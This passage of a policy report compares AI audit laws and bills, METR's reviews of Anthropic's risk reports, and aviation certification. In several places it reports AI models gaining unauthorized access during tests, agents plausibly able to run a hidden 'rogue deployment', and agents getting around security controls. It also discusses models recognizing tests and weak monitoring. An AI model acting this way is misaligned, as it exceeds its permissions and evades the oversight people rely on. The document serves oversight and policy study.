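A rate below 5% may still be too high. If 4% of the 20,000 approvals were faulty, a model would have made 800 changes to the monitoring software without proper approval, and one of them might have switched off an important alarm. The auditors should therefore also check all of the riskiest changes. They can't use those results to estimate the overall fault rate, because they did not choose these changes at random.

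The arithmetic also assumes that the list of records is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which the company unintentionally left records out. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the AI-run search it relied on had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR.

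Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. An auditor who sampled from the original list could not have found the fourth incident, however large the sample. But staff discovered the gap because they were preparing records for an outsider, which suggests that audits can improve a company's record-keeping before the auditor checks anything.

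Auditors can test whether a list is complete by starting from a different source. Corvane's auditors could take each model version that appears in customers' bills and look for the decision to release it. A version without a release decision would be a breach, and auditors would miss it if they only sampled recorded decisions.

### Controls, exceptions and the opinion

The Illinois Act also requires "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power. Compliance auditors must therefore judge quality to some extent. Corvane's auditors find that the release software requires an engineer to tick a box confirming the committee's approval, but that nothing compares the tick with the minutes. They would have to describe this weakness even if every engineer had ticked the box honestly.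 To find out whether the manager with authority to stop a release can do so in practice, they ask when she last did.

Auditors should ask for evidence from throughout the year, such as a monthly test of each filter, rather than watch a single demonstration, because a control that works on the day of the visit may have been broken for months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company's earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons turned out to have been too favorable.

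The auditors then weigh the exceptions. The Illinois Act does not define its terms "substantially complied" and "material deviations", so the auditors must use judgement. It seems reasonable to ask how much harm the breach could have caused, whether it was part of a pattern, whether the company found it first and whether anyone tried to hide it. The late meeting was a material deviation because the committee could no longer stop the release. Corvane still substantially complied, because the committee met on time for the other 39 releases. If the chair had approved ten releases by phone, the auditors should have concluded that Corvane had not substantially complied.

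Corvane may read a draft to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues consider this a matter of fairness, as long as the company can't influence the conclusions. The auditors could protect themselves by recording every change Corvane asks for.

Financial auditors can also decline to give an opinion when they lack the evidence for one. The Illinois Act does not mention this option. If Corvane withheld its security records, the auditor should still decline to give an opinion, because a statement of substantial compliance would imply that the auditor had checked them.

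### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could both report that Corvane substantially complied even if one spent two weeks reading documents and the other spent six months with access to its staff and systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell such reports apart. The levels range from an audit of a particular system over a limited time to continuous checking that a dishonest company could not defeat.

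| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | What the audit covers | Possible in January 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Heavily | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| 2 | Less, with more access to non-public information | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes few of the company's claims for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
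| 4 | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception | The same, with continuous checking | No |

An auditor might need access to the inner workings of models, training details, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews. How much of this the auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

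Neither of the levels thought achievable would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditor. A regulator should therefore put only limited weight on a clean report, especially if the company had a lot to lose from a bad one.

The Illinois Act does not set a level. Its auditors will review governance and internal controls, as at the second level, but an auditor who saw only documents Corvane selected would rely on the company about as heavily as at the first. The state could ask auditors to give the level in their reports, which would take little extra work because the Act already requires them to describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

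Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A finding about Corvane's governance might hold for a year, while one about its filter could be out of date days later if Corvane changed the filter. They would supplement periodic audits with reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The Illinois audit provides only the periodic part.

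### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No company has yet undergone an Illinois audit, but METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. METR's October 2026 review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued through a chain of eight claims that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The claims included that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that if it had, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. The company also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed, and so behave better in them than in ordinary use. In its previous report, it had rated the same risk "very low".

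*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the risk report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not alter its conclusions.

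The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

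A safety argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. If next year's models could cause a catastrophe, a report of the same quality would no longer support a rating of "low", even if nothing else at the company had changed. The review therefore offers some reassurance about the models of July 2026 but very little about later ones.

An Illinois statutory auditor would instead check whether Anthropic carried out the assessments that its framework promised and described them fairly. The company might pass easily, since the Act does not require evidence strong enough to rule out misalignment. The reviewers' point about monitoring would still matter, because the audit covers the Act's ban on misleading statements. An auditor who found that the internal evidence was noticeably worse than the public version would have to consider whether the public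 version was misleading.

The auditor would also have a legal right to the materials it needed, while METR had to work with one document. Anthropic would have to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, whatever its conclusions.

### Other completed reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of this kind, examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to act on their own in harmful ways that led to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials. METR had to assume that the company was answering many of its questions in good faith, and warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. A statutory auditor should check such answers against the company's records.

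In March 2026, METR published two reviews of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one for the version of 11 February and one for a revised version that Anthropic had sent on 3 March. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly but could improve some of the analysis. Anthropic was expected to update the public version to match the revised one. This kind of correction is useful for a safety argument, but in an audit of past conduct, a company that missed a test can only correct its description of what happened.

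In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development, which could make AI progress dangerously fast. Anthropic supplied its internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also used its earlier measurements of how well Claude models handled software tasks. An Illinois auditor would rely mostly on the company's records and would need to know a model's capabilities only if a promise in the framework depended on them.

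METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. Its main conclusion, summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. This was closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit, because METR judged the level of danger rather than whether each company had kept its own promises. All four companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered one month rather than a year.

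On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish all its safety evidence because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its conditions for evaluators include having expertise in frontier models and owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

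On 5 November, METR published two results of a high-access assessment. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic's framework required action once a model crossed that threshold, an auditor would need to determine whether the model had crossed it to decide whether the company had complied. Even a compliance audit can therefore depend on a disputed scientific judgement.

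The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement on questions where experts might disagree.

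Illinois allows similar redactions, but they make a finding about compliance less difficult to interpret than a finding about risk. The public can understand "the committee met after the release" without the minutes, but "the risk is low" is hard to evaluate without the evidence.

OpenAI has started a similar program. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

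Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

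The Illinois Act addresses only part of this criticism. A large developer will have to admit an auditor every year, so it can't end outside scrutiny by withdrawing an invitation. However, the developer still chooses its auditor, and the Act's independence test covers financial interests but not friendships.

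## Reporting, correcting faults and enforcing

An Illinois auditor delivers the finished report to the developer, and the developer decides what to black out before the state or the public sees it. The Illinois General Assembly requires the report to contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the part of the Act that the audit covers;
- any material deviations, the explanation for them, and any recommendations;
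- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- a list of the people involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer cannot black out the auditors' names just to protect their privacy, because privacy is not among the Act's grounds for redaction. An outsider could therefore notice that Corvane's lead auditor used to work for Corvane.

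### Publishing the report

If Corvane receives its report on 1 November 2028, it has 30 days, until 1 December, to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the state.

Corvane writes the summary itself, so it could announce that the auditors found substantial compliance and leave out the safety committee's late meeting. Readers would learn of the meeting only from the full report. The Act's ban on misleading statements might cover such a summary, but the Attorney General would have to prove that the omission was material. Under the New York State Senate (2026) bill, the verifier would publish the summary within 60 days of completing the report, and the developer would have to link to it within 15 days. The developer could not choose what to emphasize, but the public would not get the report. Illinois could combine the two approaches by having the auditor write the summary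 that accompanies the redacted report.

The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The Act doesn't specify which model. If it means any of the company's frontier models, Corvane must keep the 2028 report until five years after it withdraws its last frontier model. If a model caused a disaster in 2035, the retained report would help investigators find out whether auditors had noticed the weakness earlier.

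### Who may read the full report

Illinois officials have no clear right to read the full report. The Act lets the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General see it on request, but only "with redactions", so they would get the same redacted copy they had already received. The version the Senate passed had the same wording, and nobody corrected it before the signing.

The wording may be an oversight, because the Act also exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report that officials hold from freedom of information requests. That exemption would be pointless if officials could never have an unredacted report. A developer could hand over the full report voluntarily, or the Attorney General could demand it during a lawsuit. But the Attorney General would need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in the redacted passages.

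| | Illinois | New York bill | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary only | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| Who in government may see the full report | Nobody, by right | The state office that runs the law and the Attorney General, on request | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary, as soon as the IVO submits it, and the Attorney General on request |
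| How long the developer keeps it | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | At least 5 years | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | At least 5 years, with supporting materials |
| Exempt from public-records requests? | Yes, for unredacted copies | Yes | No specific exemption | Yes |

The compliance audit provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives bill are awkwardly drafted. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report, and another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. Read together, the clauses give the Under Secretary both versions.

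Officials need the full report partly to check the redactions. Suppose Corvane redacts its auditors' finding that the release software never compares an engineer's tick with the committee's minutes, citing cybersecurity. An Illinois official could not tell whether the passage might help an intruder or only embarrass Corvane. The New York verifier would have to report whether the developer's redactions to its own published safety documents were lawful. For IVO assessments, federal or participating state officials could challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on it, if necessary after reading the full text in private.

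Every extra copy of the full report is one more that someone could steal, which is a reasonable argument for withholding it from the state. Officials could avoid that risk by reading the report at the company's offices. New York's bill seems to allow this, since it would let them "inspect" the report. Illinois has already written the public-records exemption that such access would need, so its legislators would only have to amend the clause on redactions.

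The Act also gives auditors no channel for reporting directly to the state. If Corvane's auditors discovered in September that a stranger could copy its model weights, they would tell Corvane, and the confidentiality terms in their contract might stop them from telling anyone else. The Act's whistleblower protections cover only the developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would not help the auditors. An IVO, by contrast, would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

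### Acting on the recommendations

Illinois requires auditors to include any recommendations they have for improving compliance, but developers don't have to carry them out or even reply. If Corvane's auditors recommended that the release software check the committee's minutes automatically, Corvane could ignore them, and the Act would not require the next auditor to find out whether Corvane had acted on the advice.

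Ignoring it would still carry some risk. If the committee met late again the following year, Corvane would face the higher penalty for a repeat violation, and the published report would show that it had received a warning. A simple amendment could add pressure by requiring the developer to publish a reply to each recommendation. It could also require the next auditor to report whether the developer had done what it promised.

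Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act have the same gap. The bill is much stricter about IVO assessments, for which it sets a timetable. If Corvane received an assessment on 1 March, these would be the deadlines:

| Date | What must happen |
| --- | --- |
| 15 March | Corvane tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 22 March, or earlier if Corvane replies early | The IVO gives Corvane a signed opinion on whether this is adequate |
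| 31 March | Corvane sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the IVO's opinion |
| 31 March | Corvane publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

Suppose the IVO has criticized Corvane's pathogen trial for being too small. On 15 March Corvane replies that it will run a trial with 160 people in each group by the end of July and will keep selling the model in the meantime. A week later, the IVO responds that the new trial is big enough but that the model needs extra safeguards until the results arrive. Corvane has nine days to add them or tell the Under Secretary that it disagrees with its assessor.

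Two weeks is enough to plan a trial but not to run one, so it makes sense that the bill accepts a statement of what the company intends to do. However, the public might never learn about the disagreement, because the bill does not require Corvane to publish the post-assessment report.

The bill also does not directly oblige a developer to make the recommended changes. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but those rules do not appear in its list of violations that carry a penalty. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether Corvane had done what it promised, and Corvane could face a penalty if it had misrepresented its plans. The IVO would also have reason to insist on adequate fixes, since it could lose its license for recommending weak ones. These pressures might be enough, but Congress could remove the doubt by making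 it a violation to ignore mandatory corrective action.

### What a violation costs

In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's bill would apply the same limits to a developer that failed to hire a verifier. The FRONTIER Act also sets a limit of $1 million per violation, but it counts each day as a separate violation.

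Consider a developer that goes 90 days past the deadline for hiring an auditor:

| | Illinois, first violation | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | 90 × $1 million = $90 million |
| Share of yearly revenue, for a company with $5 billion | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| Share of yearly revenue, for Pellam in 2028, with $610 million | 0.16% | 14.8% |

A court could impose much less than these maximums. Going ninety days without an auditor might not even violate the Illinois Act, since a developer could argue that hiring one in December is soon enough.

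The Illinois penalty may also be lower than the cost of complying. An audit might cost about $2.3 million, a rough estimate based on AVERI's budget, so a company that cared only about money would save at least $1.3 million by skipping its first one. The penalty for missing a second could reach $3 million, which is more than the audit would cost. Large developers have other reasons to comply, such as their reputation with customers and governments, but a law shouldn't depend on them. Illinois could count each month without an auditor as a separate violation or set the maximum penalty as a share of revenue. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $150 million for the company with $5 billion.

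The federal limit has the opposite problem, because it is the same for Pellam as for a company many times its size. A judge could reduce the penalty for a smaller company, but the bill contains no guidance on how to do so.

The bill would also let courts order a developer to comply, which matters more than a financial penalty if a rich company refuses to hire an auditor. The Illinois Act provides only for penalties. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law if they had signed up to receive the reports that developers send to the Under Secretary. They would normally have to notify the federal government first, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. Illinois would lose most of its own audit law but could still sue under the federal one if federal officials did nothing.

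Illinois has another gap in its penalties. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face a penalty for failing to do so. A small developer that hid a deadly loss of control over its model would break the Act without facing a penalty under it.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, because a penalty comes after the violation and can't stop a model that is about to cause a catastrophe. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need their agreement.

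The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there was no time. If the Secretary served an order on Corvane on 1 June, for example, Corvane would have until 11 June to request a hearing. If it asked that day, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by 11 July.

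The provisional order expires seven days after that decision or on 16 July, whichever is sooner. The Secretary can replace it with a final order only between the decision and that expiry. A decision on 11 July would leave five days. If the Secretary does not issue a final order in that time, the bill does not allow another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

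An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, so Corvane couldn't avoid the order by lightly retraining the model and renaming it. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would protect developers from improvised orders and give them deadlines, written reasons and eventually judicial review. But a court could hear only constitutional claims until the order became final, so Corvane might have to wait six weeks for a full review. The procedure would also depend on one political appointee, the Secretary. If the Secretary did not want to act, an IVO's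 warning would have no further effect under this part of the bill.

The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is also loose. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable chance of serious harm, so the risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could use this wording to suspend almost any model with dangerous abilities. Congress could narrow the power by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

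The Illinois Act contains no emergency powers.

### Whether once a year is often enough

A yearly audit can establish reasonably well whether a company kept its promises, since a meeting held late is still a breach even if discovered a year later. But it is a poor way to warn anyone of a current danger.

If Corvane's late committee meeting had happened in October, just after the auditors finished, rather than in May, people outside the company might not have learned of it until the following autumn. If breaches occur at random times, the average time until the next audit begins is six months with yearly audits and three months with audits every six months. The public must then wait for the auditor to write the report and the developer to publish it. Corvane made 40 release decisions in 2028, or about one every nine days, so the latest report would never cover its newest models.

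Much can change between yearly reports, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. An intrusion by one of its models went unnoticed from January to August, its newest models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, and by August the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. An auditor who finished in early January would have seen almost none of this, and the next yearly report would have come out after it had all happened.

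### Faster reports and assessments after incidents

The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs report at least every six months, and more often if they judged the risks required it. Anthropic (2026) proposed similar timing in its June policy framework, which asks governments to make developers disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Developers would write these risk reports themselves but would also have to hire an independent evaluator. Illinois sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for the incidents it covers.

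Six months can still be too long to wait, so the bill would add supplemental reports. An IVO would have seven days to submit one after determining that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, that the fixes it had recommended were no longer adequate, or that the developer's account of its fixes had become inaccurate. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and the IVO another seven to assess the reply. The Under Secretary would receive both within 21 days after the developer received the supplemental report.

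The seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, even if the danger arose earlier. If Corvane quietly weakened its filter on 1 April and the IVO did not notice until 20 June, a report on 27 June would be on time. Supplements therefore work only if the IVO keeps watching between its regular reports. The bill would give the IVO the access it needs for "ongoing monitoring". It does not require the developer to publish the supplements.

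The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for reasons such as a critical safety incident, a substantial modification to a model, or a need to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The last reason resembles the rechecking of auditors' work that helped in Gujarat. But these rechecks would be optional, and the bill doesn't stop the Under Secretary from asking an IVO to check its own findings. A better rule would assign a different IVO and require a minimum number of rechecks each year.

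Post-incident assessments also depend on officials hearing about incidents. The federal bill would count any theft of model weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident, while Illinois counts them only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A 2026 attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why this difference matters. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another organization's systems. Yet it is unclear whether the attack met California's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

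### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals would go further and station outsiders inside the companies all year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists resident evaluators among its principles for AI legislation, along with government power to block risky training. The essay came out on 30 November, five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

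A week later, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it.

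The California bill would also cover more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*), partly because it lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, subject to technical fixes, and reports that the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor and that several employees of leading AI companies have praised it.

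The bill's most important difference from the Illinois law is that the state would assign evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one or replace a strict one.

A resident evaluator would notice some problems much sooner. Corvane's auditors learned in September that the committee's chair had approved a release by phone in May. An evaluator working in the building might have heard about the call the same day and objected before the release.

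The largest companies could probably afford a resident team. Bauer-Kahan's office gives no cost estimate in its summary of the bill, but at AVERI's figure of $460,000 per person per year, a team of five would cost $2.3 million a year, the same as the yearly audit. That is less than 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and about 2.3% of the research and development budget for a developer that spends just over $100 million a year. A second full audit each year would add about the same amount but leave the company unobserved between visits.

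Resident evaluators would also learn a great deal about unreleased models, so the state would have to protect that information and limit who could join the teams. The risk of the "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards warned about would grow the longer evaluators stayed.

Bank supervision offers some evidence that examiners who work inside a company may become too deferential to it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed the New York Fed's staff about what had gone wrong. He concluded that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. He did not compare them with examiners who worked elsewhere, so we can't tell from his review how much of the problem came from working inside the banks.

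California could reduce the risk by moving evaluators to a different company every two or three years and barring them, for some time after they leave, from working for any company they had evaluated. It could also have colleagues who never work at the company review their conclusions. A separate firm could still carry out a yearly compliance audit and check whether the evaluators had raised problems that they never reported to the state. Combining the two arrangements would cost more than either alone, about $4.6 million a year per developer on the same assumptions.

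Federal law could prevent California from trying any of this. The FRONTIER Act's override of state audit rules would almost certainly cover embedded evaluators. But the bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Newsweek points out that the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could also conflict with some of California's proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

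## How aviation, nuclear power, shipping and medical devices do it

A large developer in Illinois can release a frontier model without anyone's approval, as long as it has filed its disclosure statement and publishes a transparency report. By contrast, a utility can't start a nuclear reactor without a license, and an airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft type that no government has approved. Shipping companies and makers of breast implants also need certificates before they can operate or sell their products, although private firms issue most of these. All four industries have decades of experience with how certification can fail.

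### Certifying aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft at three stages. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane is safe to fly. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that its design meets detailed published rules, using calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would probably destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight.

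An airworthiness certificate normally has no expiry date, but it stays valid only while the owner maintains the plane according to the rules. Regulators call this continuing airworthiness. Manufacturers must report certain serious defects to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them. The agency can then order every owner of that type of plane to inspect or repair it, or it can ground the whole fleet.

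The FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' own staff. Under its delegation program, selected Boeing employees decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. The FAA (2026) describes their unit as an independent group within the company, but Boeing pays their salaries. Regulators in other countries delegate work too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best and regulators have limited staff.

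### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, two planes crashed after MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor on each plane, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of what Boeing's delegated staff did. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. In the table, "representatives" means the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

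| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the representatives did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes 4 seconds | Four knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | One agreed with the plan |
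| 2015 | Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor | One asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS |
| 2016 | Boeing did not properly address a concern about pilots coping with repeated activations | One raised the concern inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered planes with a sensor warning that it knew did not work | One knew and did not tell the FAA |

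Some of these people were trying to do their job. The committee acknowledges that not all of the cases broke the rules, and in several, no rule required the representative to pass the information on. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. Corvane's pathogen trial had the same weakness on a much smaller scale, since it met the company's own test but that test was too small.

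Boeing's 2016 internal survey suggests why the representatives kept quiet. Among respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how many gave in to the pressure.

Other inquiries disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer.

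The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA's own managers had overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favor, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. The agency's offices also communicated badly. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. A regulator that did all the work itself could have made similar mistakes if it had the same managers and communicated as poorly.

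Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX case that AI auditors must be genuinely independent of the companies they audit. Every AI audit law and bill so far at least requires an outside auditor. But that auditor will still depend on tests run by the developer's staff, who may feel the same pressure as Boeing's. Illinois addresses this in part by requiring large developers to let the staff who manage catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must also give each person who reports a danger monthly updates on the investigation, and must normally share the reports with directors every quarter. But the Illinois Act does not require anyone to report a bad test result to the auditor, and the 737 MAX case suggests that permission to speak up may not be enough.

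### What the 2020 reform changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each employee who joins a large manufacturer's delegated unit and to assign agency staff to advise them. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. Except for routine designs, the FAA can't delegate its safety findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

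The certification of the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, shows how much more of the work the FAA now does. The FAA (2026) approved it in August after almost a decade. The agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot warnings and other safety-critical areas, and required changes to the software and the engines' anti-ice system. Some of the delay came from redesigning the anti-ice system rather than from closer checks.

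The reform did not prevent a different kind of failure in January 2024, when a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The design was sound, but Boeing had assembled the plane badly. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

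A production limit is a useful penalty because it hurts a manufacturer more than a fine but does less damage than grounding every plane. In 2015, for example, Boeing settled 13 FAA investigations for $12 million, about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit it made from 2010 to 2015. An AI regulator could apply a similar limit to how many customers can use a new model until the developer fixes its controls. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could impose such a limit, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

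The FAA also found a sensible way to decide when to trust Boeing again. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency took turns issuing them, a week at a time. After eight months of data showed similar results in both sets of weeks, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of them on 20 July 2026. However, Boeing knew the agency was comparing them, so the results do not show how the company will behave once the comparison ends. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests the FAA should keep rechecking some planes without warning.

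### Licensing and inspecting nuclear plants

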